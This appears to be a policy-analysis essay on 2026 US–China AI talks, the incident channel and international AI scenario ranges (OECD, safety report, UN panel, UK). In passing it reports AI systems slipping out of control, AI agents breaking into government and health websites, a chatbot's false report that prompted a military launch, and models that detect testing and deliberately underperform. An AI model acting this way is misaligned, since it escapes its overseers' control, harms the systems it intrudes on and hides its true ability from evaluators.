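Alarm rose a great deal in 2026, though not everywhere. By August the British research group CLTR had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control, 306 of them in July alone, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the US–China talks. Most of these were presumably much smaller than the Hugging Face break-in. Huxiu also relays a CNN story of 18 September that in the spring an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported a Chinese cargo ship to be carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before a senior analyst reread the report and called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment.

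Von der Leyen reported that company heads were also telling governments to slow down on self-improving AI. Miliband and Kratsios gave opposite replies to Altman and Amodei at the Security Council, which is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Their governments saw the same evidence but disagreed about what to do. This favours the interests explanation, although Kratsios may have thought the danger smaller than Miliband did.

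*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, notes that President Trump had repeatedly and publicly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Xi was more measured and said the technology must develop under human control. Trump's dismissals fit the harder version of the interests explanation, in which the leading country plays down the danger. They fit the expectations explanation just as well, because if Trump really did not believe in the danger, the shared alarm that the test needs was missing.

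The timing also weakens any claim that the alarm in September produced that month's agreement. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, two months before the company heads spoke at the UN. Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish to talk to fear of losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. They took American concern about safety as a sign of weakness, much as one would expect from Fearon's account of strategic forecasts.

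The preparatory talks for the summit were part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for about eight hours. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Huxiu reports that Greer said export controls on chips were not on the agenda, and concludes that the incident line addresses accidents but not the AI race. The Chinese negotiators attended even though American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies earlier that month of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

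*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended, reports that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the two men met. Both governments later announced an AI dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This is the most direct evidence of motive from the period, and it concerns the race with China rather than the pace of AI progress. But it may not be the full explanation, since a president who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to give up any of his lead to reduce it.

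The company commitment of 29 September is useful evidence here because it was not part of any treaty. A government that was alarmed but feared handing China the lead could still have taken domestic measures that would hardly slow companies down, such as requiring them to report escaped agents to a public agency. Instead, the White House accepted a "morally binding" promise that leaves public authorities out. Either low official concern or the companies' influence would explain that choice better than fear of China does.

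### Two texts and two names

The two governments published separate English texts about what they had agreed. The White House released its fact sheet on the state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

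In the American text, the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The two passages are otherwise nearly identical. Both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both announce a bilateral channel for incidents, which the American text calls "SI incidents" and the Chinese text "AI incidents". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence, like the Chinese text.

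"Super intelligence" is only Trump's new name for AI, so the term is not evidence that Washington wanted to discuss machines far beyond human ability while Beijing had in mind the AI already in use. Neither text contains a forecast of when AI will reach any level of ability.

The name did produce a small disagreement. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government did not use the name in its own text. In November, a Xinhua article reported that Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence" and that Xi warned about the security risks of artificial intelligence. Chinese officials apparently let Trump use the term but declined to adopt it themselves.

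This case is mildly awkward for Nagar's argument about definitions, since the two governments used different names for the subject of their dialogue and still settled its purpose and timing. They could do so because they were only agreeing to talk. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected trouble at the next step. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it asks what would count as a major risk and which model behaviour would count as a serious loss of control, and argues that the two sides cannot coordinate if they define these differently. Huxiu describes a similar dispute over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and adds that China insists on reciprocity so that Washington does not set the definition alone. A dispute about definitions can therefore be a dispute about power, because whoever defines a major risk decides which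 projects the other side has to explain.

The United States and China had already described the same agreement differently after the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the readouts and found that the White House promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu called "a mutually useful ambiguity". The two sides' passages on AI in September differed less, probably because they committed both sides to so little.

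### The November talks

In the weeks before the next meeting, both sides described the dialogue as more than an exchange of views. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said on 23 October that the two countries should also discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said "our interests will not always coincide", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips. The new limits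 also covered data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI because it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks so that AI always remains under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

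Bessent reported the main result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". Xiong's account does not mention a military agreement, so its exact terms are uncertain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, adds that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

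It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still due as of 17 November, and officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as planned for November and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. No public account of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December.

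The autumn's agreements therefore match the interests column of the table better than the expectations column. The two governments agreed to warn each other, to compare tests and to keep humans in charge of major military action, none of which required either side to give up a lead. They kept fighting over chips, and Trump continued to refuse global rules. The military agreement also had a precedent. In November 2024, more than a year and a half before the Hugging Face break-in, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rivals could evidently make such narrow deals without being very alarmed about AI.

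China's appeals for human control are not strong evidence of its expectations either. China is behind in chips, so joint rules would probably hold back its rival more than itself. An offer of a major concession, such as the access to model weights and training that Wilkinson and colleagues think Beijing cannot accept, would be stronger evidence, but there is no public sign of one.

### Whether this was the crisis

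Wilkinson and colleagues published their forecast in March 2026, before that summer's incidents. Their three examples of an AI crisis were financial markets frozen by a chain of AI failures, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, and model failures that show people have less control than they think. The Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions into government websites resemble the third. If the forecast is right, governments should have found it easier to agree after these incidents.

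Governments found coordination slightly easier. The incident channel resembles one of the paper's recommendations, to build back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones" before they are needed. AI agents from an American company had just broken into Australia's health portal, and a warning line suited that problem well. But the paper also expected a true crisis to weaken vetoes and make binding coordination possible, and that did not happen.

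Their study of past crises in finance, cybersecurity and public health suggests why. They found that the response depends on how leaders frame an event, whether anyone's authority to act is accepted, whether a route for coordination already exists, and whether the main players' incentives line up. In 2026 the company heads framed the incidents as a warning about loss of control, but Trump told the UN that such fears were laughable. The US government left authority with the companies' boards. Negotiators used the existing trade talks to coordinate, but the two powers' incentives lined up on little besides avoiding accidents. Nobody reported mass casualties or a market collapse, so the incidents also lacked the concentrated harm that the paper associates with policy change.

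The paper's idea of a crisis is vague, though. If no treaty follows an alarming event, one can always say that the event was not bad enough. The forecast would be easier to test if it included, in advance, a level of damage that should be enough. Wilkinson and colleagues also studied only three crises in detail, chosen for their differences in impact and response, and they accept that not every crisis changes governance.

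Chernobyl, which they cite as a crisis that broke a deadlock, supports a more modest reading, because governments agreed quickly only on sharing news of accidents. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects may cross borders, but they took until 1994 to adopt one on reactor safety. The incident channel of 2026 was set up as quickly after the Hugging Face break-in, but it is weaker than the notification convention because it has no published threshold for when a government must use it.

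The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December were an early test of what the channel covers. Washington had told Britain in advance, but neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether China received a warning. The discovery may not count as an incident, and a warning could have helped Chinese hackers. The episode still shows that a government that promises to share news of dangers can soon have a reason to keep them secret.

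### Refusals to sign or endorse

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration calling for AI that is inclusive, open and safe, but the United States and Britain did not. In his speech there, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. If anything, his high expectations of AI were the reason he gave for not regulating it heavily, so low expectations do not explain his refusal.

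Britain gave a nearly opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. Wilkinson and colleagues give the suspicion some support, describing how the British government promised regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. If both countries meant what they said, the United States refused to sign because the text went too far and Britain because it was too weak, a difference that a count of signatures would miss.

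In February 2026 Time magazine reported that the United States had declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, and Bengio confirmed it. American officials had commented on drafts, and the United States had backed the first report. More than 30 governments and international organisations supported the second, including China and the EU. The US government did not publicly explain its decision.

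In the same month, only the United States and Paraguay voted in the General Assembly against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach. But the United States then joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the Delhi summit's declaration, which contained only voluntary commitments. Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

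Most of this fits a government that signs non-binding texts but rejects those that give authority to an international body. The safety report is an exception, because the United States refused to back it even though doing so created no obligations. American officials may have disagreed with its account of the risks, which would support Nagar, or feared that regulators would quote it. The administration was also leaving other international institutions, including the World Health Organization, and may have rejected the report out of the same general dislike. The administration gave no reason for the refusal, so its motive is unclear.

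The strongest support for the expectations explanation is Britain's change of position. In February 2025 it refused to sign the mild Paris declaration, but by September 2026 its foreign secretary was promising to seek a single set of global standards. Its dependence on American companies had not obviously changed in between, but it had new evidence about AI, because its own testers had measured rapid progress and agents had begun breaking into real systems. But the change may be smaller than it looks. Britain complained in 2025 that the Paris text was too weak on security, so it could have wanted firmer rules all along, and it has not yet had to give anything up for its 2026 promise.

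### How much these cases can settle

There are perhaps eight relevant episodes since 2025, and they are not independent. The United States is the main refuser in nearly all of them, under one president who also distrusts international bodies on subjects unrelated to AI. The episodes are therefore much stronger evidence about his administration's habits than about governments in general.

The events of autumn 2026 alone should change an observer's mind only a little about whether interests or expectations cause the deadlock, because only some governments took the shock seriously. A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose an observer thought in August 2026 that the two explanations were equally likely, and that if interests were the cause, there was a 90 percent chance of seeing only narrow agreements by December. If expectations were the cause and alarm had risen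 everywhere, that chance might have been 20 percent, and seeing only narrow agreements would have raised the observer's confidence in the interests explanation to about 82 percent. With a sceptical president in Washington, narrow agreements are also likely under the expectations explanation, perhaps 60 percent, so confidence in the interests explanation rises only from 50 to 60 percent.

Comparisons within one government are more informative because more of the background is constant. The Trump administration changed its policy on AI and hacking within months of seeing what Mythos could do. Its position on global governance was the same in September 2026 as in Paris 19 months earlier, although the evidence about AI had changed greatly. Officials who respond to new evidence in one field but not in another probably have a reason other than their forecast for keeping the second policy unchanged,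 such as the American lead, the companies' wishes or a dislike of international bodies.

This reasoning applies to limits on the most capable models, where the United States and China can each block an agreement. It applies less to countries without leading laboratories, which are not competing to build those models. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the diplomats who would negotiate for these countries remain largely unaware of AI's implications. For these governments, differing expectations may well determine how many officials they assign to AI and what they would give up for an agreement.

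The clearest evidence would come from a government whose place in the AI race changed while its information about AI progress did not. The leading American and Chinese models are already close on one public ranking, in which people choose between two anonymous answers. Huxiu, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the top American model leads by 39 points, enough to win about 55 percent of votes against the top Chinese model. If a Chinese company took a clear lead, and American officials then began calling for global rules while Chinese officials began warning against overregulation, it would be hard to believe that either government's earlier position had reflected its forecast of AI progress.

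## How international assessments build their ranges of AI scenarios

Governments that disagree about the pace of AI progress can still start from the same description of where it might lead. In 2026 they could choose between an OECD paper, the second International AI Safety Report and the first report of the UN's scientific panel. The OECD paper and the safety report each give an unweighted scenario range, meaning a set of futures they describe as plausible without assigning a probability to any.

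### The OECD's four scenarios

The most detailed range of scenarios is in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by OECD staff (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It appeared in February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025. Its acknowledgements list nine countries whose delegations commented, including Britain, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The paper carries a notice that it should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its members.

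The assessments drew first on published research into what has driven AI progress and what might stop it. For a decade companies have improved models mainly by making them larger, and since 2010 the computing used to train the leading models has more than quadrupled every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that companies could continue at this pace until about 2030, when electricity supply would start to limit them. By then, the largest training run would use 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It might draw 6 gigawatts of power, compared with average use of 477 gigawatts across the whole United States. Nobody knows whether larger models will go on improving at the same rate, or whether investors will keep paying for them.

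It is also uncertain how far reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can improve. Companies train them by rewarding correct answers. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, and the skill may not carry over to less clearly defined work. It is unclear, too, how much AI speeds up its own development. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with coding assistants finished 26 percent more tasks. In another trial, the assistants slowed experienced programmers by about 20 percent, although the programmers believed they had worked faster.

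Hobbs and colleagues then interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics. They asked what the best systems would reliably do by 2030, what those systems would still fail at, and what evidence supported either view. Eight of the experts work at universities, one works at Britain's AI Security Institute, and none works for a company that builds leading models. A larger OECD expert group reviewed the draft scenarios.

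The scenarios describe ability using nine indicators that the OECD published in 2025. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (how well a system monitors its own reasoning), learning and memory, vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, with level 5 roughly equal to human ability. The OECD rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every indicator. The scenarios' levels for 2030 are their authors' judgements, which they call hypothetical.

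Hobbs and colleagues added numbers based on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can finish by itself. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and its headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For software work, they started from 137 minutes, a figure that had been doubling about every seven months. If that pace holds, it will double eight times between October 2025 and mid-2030, reaching about 35,000 minutes. That is 24 days of 24 hours each, because they count a month as 43,830 minutes. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks.

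The other scenarios change the pace. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. If it accelerates, each comes 10 percent faster than the last. If it stalls, the task length doubles once more and then stops growing.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Software task it finishes half the time | Indicator levels | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Short, clearly defined tasks, with detailed instructions and checking by people | 4 hours | 2 to 3 | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
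| Progress slows | Computer tasks that take a person hours or days; people define the task and review important decisions | 2 days | 2 to 4 | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional projects of about a month, if they are purely digital; people set the goal and the limits | 24 days | 3 to 4 | The steady doubling of computer chips' power |
| Progress accelerates | Almost all professional digital work, including pursuing broad goals and revising them | More than a month | 4 to 5 | The cost of reading DNA, 2000 to 2020 |

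In every scenario, AI is weaker at physical work than at intellectual work. Even if progress accelerates, robots still lag behind people in most jobs they were not designed for. Hobbs and colleagues describe two variants of each scenario to allow for some abilities advancing faster than others. One is "Forgetful AI", which plans and creates well but cannot learn on the job. The two variants of accelerating progress are AGI and superintelligence. AGI here means matching people on all nine indicators, a stricter test than most because it includes robotics.

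The arrival date of the accelerated scenario depends heavily on the assumed speed-up. The paper uses 10 percent per doubling, a figure it describes as relatively arbitrary. At 30 percent, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3 percent in 2034.

### Why the authors called all four plausible

Hobbs and colleagues kept a scenario if the evidence was too weak to discount it, and they list reasons for and against each. Progress could stall because larger models bring smaller gains, or because researchers run out of new ideas, as in earlier AI "winters". But five years would probably bring at least some better methods, and even disappointing growth in model size should bring some progress. Progress could accelerate because AI already helps to find better algorithms, but even AI systems that were excellent researchers would need computing power and electricity for their experiments, and both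 might stay scarce.

This bar is low enough that a future with a 2 percent chance and one with a 50 percent chance can both clear it. A finance ministry comparing a measure's cost with the loss it might prevent, as Governments A and B did in the earlier examples, would have to supply its own probability.

The paper gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, on the grounds that the uncertainty is too great. The nine experts interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions, and percentages would have suggested a precision that nobody had. But their answers did give a rough weighting. When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts described abilities that matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, though some also thought superintelligence by 2030 plausible and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The paper reports these expectations in a late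 chapter but leaves them out of the executive summary, so an official who read only the summary would not learn that the experts favoured the middle of the range.

### The International AI Safety Report

The OECD's work reached a wider audience the same month through the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). In his foreword, Bengio credits the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute with the research behind the report's more specific scenarios and forecasts. The executive summary condenses the OECD's four scenarios into three, saying progress by 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. It describes current trends as consistent with continued improvement but gives no probabilities for the three paths.

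The first edition, published in January 2025, gave three similar possibilities. *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes it as saying that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". The 2026 wording extends this range downwards by adding a plateau.

The OECD paper and the safety report should not count as independent evidence for the same range. Seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also worked on the safety report, Bengio as its chair and six as senior advisers. Hobbs and colleagues also thank the safety report's writers for their input.

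More than 30 people wrote the safety report, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, who set out the normal-technology view with Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan is a senior adviser to the report, as are Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic effects, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that people could lose control of AI. The contributors disagree so much that a wide range of scenarios was probably the only one they could all accept.

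Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members. The list includes China, India, Britain and the EU but not the United States, which reportedly declined to back the report. The panel commented on a full draft, but the report describes its role as "technical feedback only". Members could point out errors or missing studies, but the writers had full discretion over the content and took up comments "where appropriate". A government that thought the accelerating scenario was alarmist could say so through its nominee, but could not have it removed.

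According to its disclaimer, the safety report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any contributor or any government that supported it. Gilbert + Tobin's title compares the report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. A government that later disputes a finding in one of those summaries is therefore contradicting something its own delegates accepted. No government approved the safety report's range of scenarios in that way, so China's nomination of an expert to comment on the report does not commit Beijing to any of its three paths.

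Because the report does not need any government's approval, its writers do not have to soften findings to get it. The UK government presented the absence of government and industry influence as a strength of the 2025 edition. But a suspicious government could see the report as a British project, because the UK's AI Security Institute supplies nine of the 14 people named in its secretariat and the British Crown owns the copyright.

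### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger official mandate but gives a less varied account of AI's future. The General Assembly established it by resolution in 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026), and Bengio chairs it jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. The members include two people each from the United States and China and one each from Russia and Iran. All 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their task is to record scientific evidence, agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy.

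The resolution also limits the panel to non-military matters, so the panel can't assess the central claim of the dominance doctrine, that AI would let one state disarm another. Whether that claim is true is a large part of what the United States and China would need to agree about.

The panel's first output was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which members presented to governments in Geneva in early July. It describes a single path for AI's abilities. In the short term, larger models and reasoning systems spread, and early agents handle real tasks. In the medium term, agents work together in networks and AI merges with robotics. In the long term, agents improve themselves and the technology accelerates exponentially. The panel mentions shortages of energy and good data as constraints on progress, but it describes no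 future in which progress stops. It also gives no dates for the three stages, so a government that expects self-improving AI in 2029 and one that expects it in 2060 could both accept the sequence.

The panel gives a very wide range for economic effects. At the low end, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. In one model of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel takes these estimates from earlier research and does not weight them. It also cites a survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, which gives a median forecast. The panel is thus fairly confident that AI's abilities will keep growing but very unsure how they will affect the economy, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's current view.

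The report represents a "broad consensus" of the panel's members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Governments voted on the panel's membership but not on the report's content. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026), and could still include alternative scenarios.

### Britain's five scenarios

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published by Britain's Government Office for Science on 15 June, gives officials a range of scenarios to test policies against. It updates a set the office drew up in 2023. Like the OECD, the office gave no probabilities, and it states that the document is not government policy. The five scenarios fall into three trajectories, which the office defines by comparing AI with people.

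| OECD scenario | Nearest British trajectory for 2030 | British scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | None | None |
| Progress slows | AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress accelerates | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

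The OECD paper describes what AI will be able to do, and the British paper adds what might follow. The British paper combines ability with five other uncertainties: who controls the models and can use them, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Progress is equally slow in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most harms, while in Open Frontier, AI spreads widely, many people lose their jobs and security measures struggle. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same rate of progress as each other. In Augmented Growth, labour markets adapt and international standards keep most systems secure, while in Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks and the profits go largely to companies abroad.

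To build its scenarios in 2023, the office took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Its analysts removed combinations whose outcomes made little sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Because the vote favoured variety over likelihood, it gives no reason to treat the five as equally probable.

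The British report has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. One of its main findings is that AI's capabilities will continue to increase, and it argues that even after a marked slowdown, building existing systems into products would bring further gains. It was written with eight more months of evidence than the OECD's report, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Testing the ranges against 2026

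The OECD's stalled scenario, in which AI can complete 4-hour software tasks in mid-2030, has matched events least well. METR's estimate for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared, was about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. Two years earlier it was 4 minutes. Under the OECD paper's assumptions, even the accelerating scenario would have reached only about 4 hours by February 2026.

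The level in the "slows" scenario also looks too low. In that scenario, AI can finish two-day (48-hour) tasks in mid-2030, which is two doublings above 12 hours. The UN panel reports that METR's measure has doubled about every 4.6 months since October 2024. At that pace, AI would have reached 48 hours around November 2026, more than three years earlier than in the scenario, and would reach the 24 days of the "continues" scenario in the spring of 2028.

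Other measures show the same trend. The OECD paper recorded a rise in scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, from 2 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. By the spring of 2026 the best score was 88 percent, according to the UN panel. An Epoch AI index that combines about 40 tests rose by 15.3 points a year after April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. The panel concluded that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. In the "slows" scenario, AI is capable of "researcher-level structured reasoning" in mathematics and science by 2030. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December suggest that unreleased models already do some work at that level.

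These results are evidence against the capability levels in the lower scenarios, but progress could still slow or stop from here. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. A plateau that began then would leave AI far more capable than it is in their stalled scenario, and a government that had prepared only for 4-hour tasks would be unprepared for it. The low end of the range now needs a higher starting point, which the British set already has because its slowest trajectory starts from the AI of 2026.

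The OECD range was also harder to correct because it gave no probabilities. A forecaster who had given a stall a 20 percent chance in October 2025 could have cut it to 5 percent the following spring, and readers would have seen the change. Without probabilities, a scenario can only be kept or removed. The safety report will therefore probably list a plateau alongside the other paths until its next edition, however much less likely a plateau has become.

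Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. METR's 12 hours is the length of task a model completes half the time, a success rate few employers would accept from a person. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes how METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the length for other success rates. If *h* is the length at 50 percent success and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the length at which the model succeeds with probability *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). The OECD's starting figure of 137 minutes came from OpenAI's GPT-5, which managed 26 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, implying a *β* of about 0.83. With the same *β*, 12 hours at 50 percent would be a little over 2 hours at 80 percent. Bengio and colleagues, using older results, wrote in February that AI could "reliably" do some half-hour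 coding tasks. A minister could therefore hear figures of half an hour and 12 hours in the same month from two careful sources.

METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), even its updated set of tests contains relatively few tasks that the newest models fail. The latest estimates therefore depend on a handful of hard tasks and could be too high or too low. The UN panel notes that, on tests in general, models may have memorised the answers during training, which raises their scores, and that some models can tell when they are being tested and could deliberately do worse.

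The accelerating scenario now looks more likely but is far from confirmed. It requires human-level ability on seven of the nine indicators by 2030, including social interaction and learning on the job, and near-human ability in robotics. In July the UN panel still listed reliability, factual accuracy, physical systems and complex multi-step projects among AI's weaknesses. In the OECD's data, the time that AI could drive a car without help was doubling only every 20 months, about a third as fast as for software.

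The evidence on economic effects gives the least support to the upper scenarios. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The UN panel suggests that fast technical progress can coexist with weak productivity partly because firms must spend on training, data and reorganisation before their output rises. If so, weak effects now are not a reliable indicator of effects in 2030. Weak effects would also be expected under Slow Burn and the normal-technology view, and the year's results rule out neither. The panel also warns that most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, which makes it a poor guide for the governments of most of the world's workers.

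## Whether shared ranges narrow the differences or cover them

The OECD paper and the International AI Safety Report give every government the same list of futures, but each government decides for itself how likely they are. Before reading the OECD's four scenarios, hypothetical government A sees a 5 percent chance that progress stalls, 15 percent that it slows, 40 percent that it continues and 40 percent that it accelerates. Hypothetical government B's figures are 35, 45, 18 and 2 percent. The two governments differ by 38 points on acceleration, the scenario that gives the strongest reason to limit the most capable AI.

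### What a list of plausible futures can change

News should raise a government's estimate of a scenario's probability only if the news was more likely to arrive in that scenario than in the others. The assessment that all four scenarios are plausible favours none of them, so it gives neither government a reason to change its estimates. Both could sincerely endorse it and still have estimates 38 points apart.

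A government that had dismissed a scenario completely would have to give it some weight. If everyone took "plausible" to mean at least 5 percent, B would raise its estimate of acceleration from 2 percent to 5 percent, and the gap would shrink to 35 points. But Hobbs and colleagues set no such minimum, so B would not have to change its estimate.

Ruling out a scenario may do little to narrow the differences between governments. If the assessment showed that progress would not stall, each government would redistribute the probability it had given to a stall among the other three scenarios, in proportion to their existing probabilities. A's estimate of acceleration would rise to 42 percent (40 out of the remaining 95) and B's to 3 percent (2 out of 65). B would have learned a lot, because it had thought a stall quite likely, but it would move most of that probability to slow progress, raising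 its estimate of that scenario to 69 percent. The gap on acceleration would grow from 38 to 39 points. The Government Office for Science took roughly this step for British officials when it published scenarios without a stall.

A stated probability gives both governments a figure to move towards. If A put the chance of acceleration at 40 percent, B put it at 2 and the assessment gave 20, moving halfway to the assessment's figure would bring A to 30 percent and B to 11. The gap would halve from 38 points to 19. This would happen even if 20 percent were badly wrong, because moving halfway to any common figure halves the gap. But both governments would have to trust the assessors. If only A moved, the gap would still be 28 points.

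| What both governments learn | A's estimate of acceleration | B's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four scenarios are plausible | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Progress will not stall | 42% | 3% | 39 points |
| The assessors give acceleration 20%, and each moves halfway | 30% | 11% | 19 points |
| An event occurs that is eight times as likely if progress is accelerating | 84% | 14% | 70 points |
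| A second such event occurs | 98% | 57% | 41 points |

The last two rows show what happens when the governments learn from events instead. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, each government multiplies its odds on acceleration by eight. A's odds rise from 2:3 to 16:3, and B's from 1:49 to 8:49. They interpret the event the same way, yet the gap between their probabilities nearly doubles, because the same evidence moves an undecided government much further than a sceptical one. The gap starts to narrow only after a second event. An eventful year such as 2026 could therefore have pushed governments apart even if all of them had taken the evidence seriously.

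### How readers fill in a range

Real readers are less consistent than Governments A and B. When a range comes without any indication of where the truth probably lies, they decide that for themselves. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) reported two studies of how people imagine the probabilities inside an ambiguous numerical range. People's motivations and worldviews affected which values they thought likely, even after the researchers allowed for numerical skill and general reasoning ability. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

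Officials told that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2060 could also read the range to suit their views. One who dislikes regulation might picture most of the probability in the 2050s, and one who wants a bigger security budget might picture it before 2032. Neither would feel that they were disputing the range. The remedy that worked in the studies is hard to apply to the OECD scenarios, which were deliberately left without a probability distribution, so there is no correct reading to explain. The comparison is limited because the studies tested individuals reading numerical ranges. In a government, colleagues may catch a convenient reading, or they may share the motive behind it.

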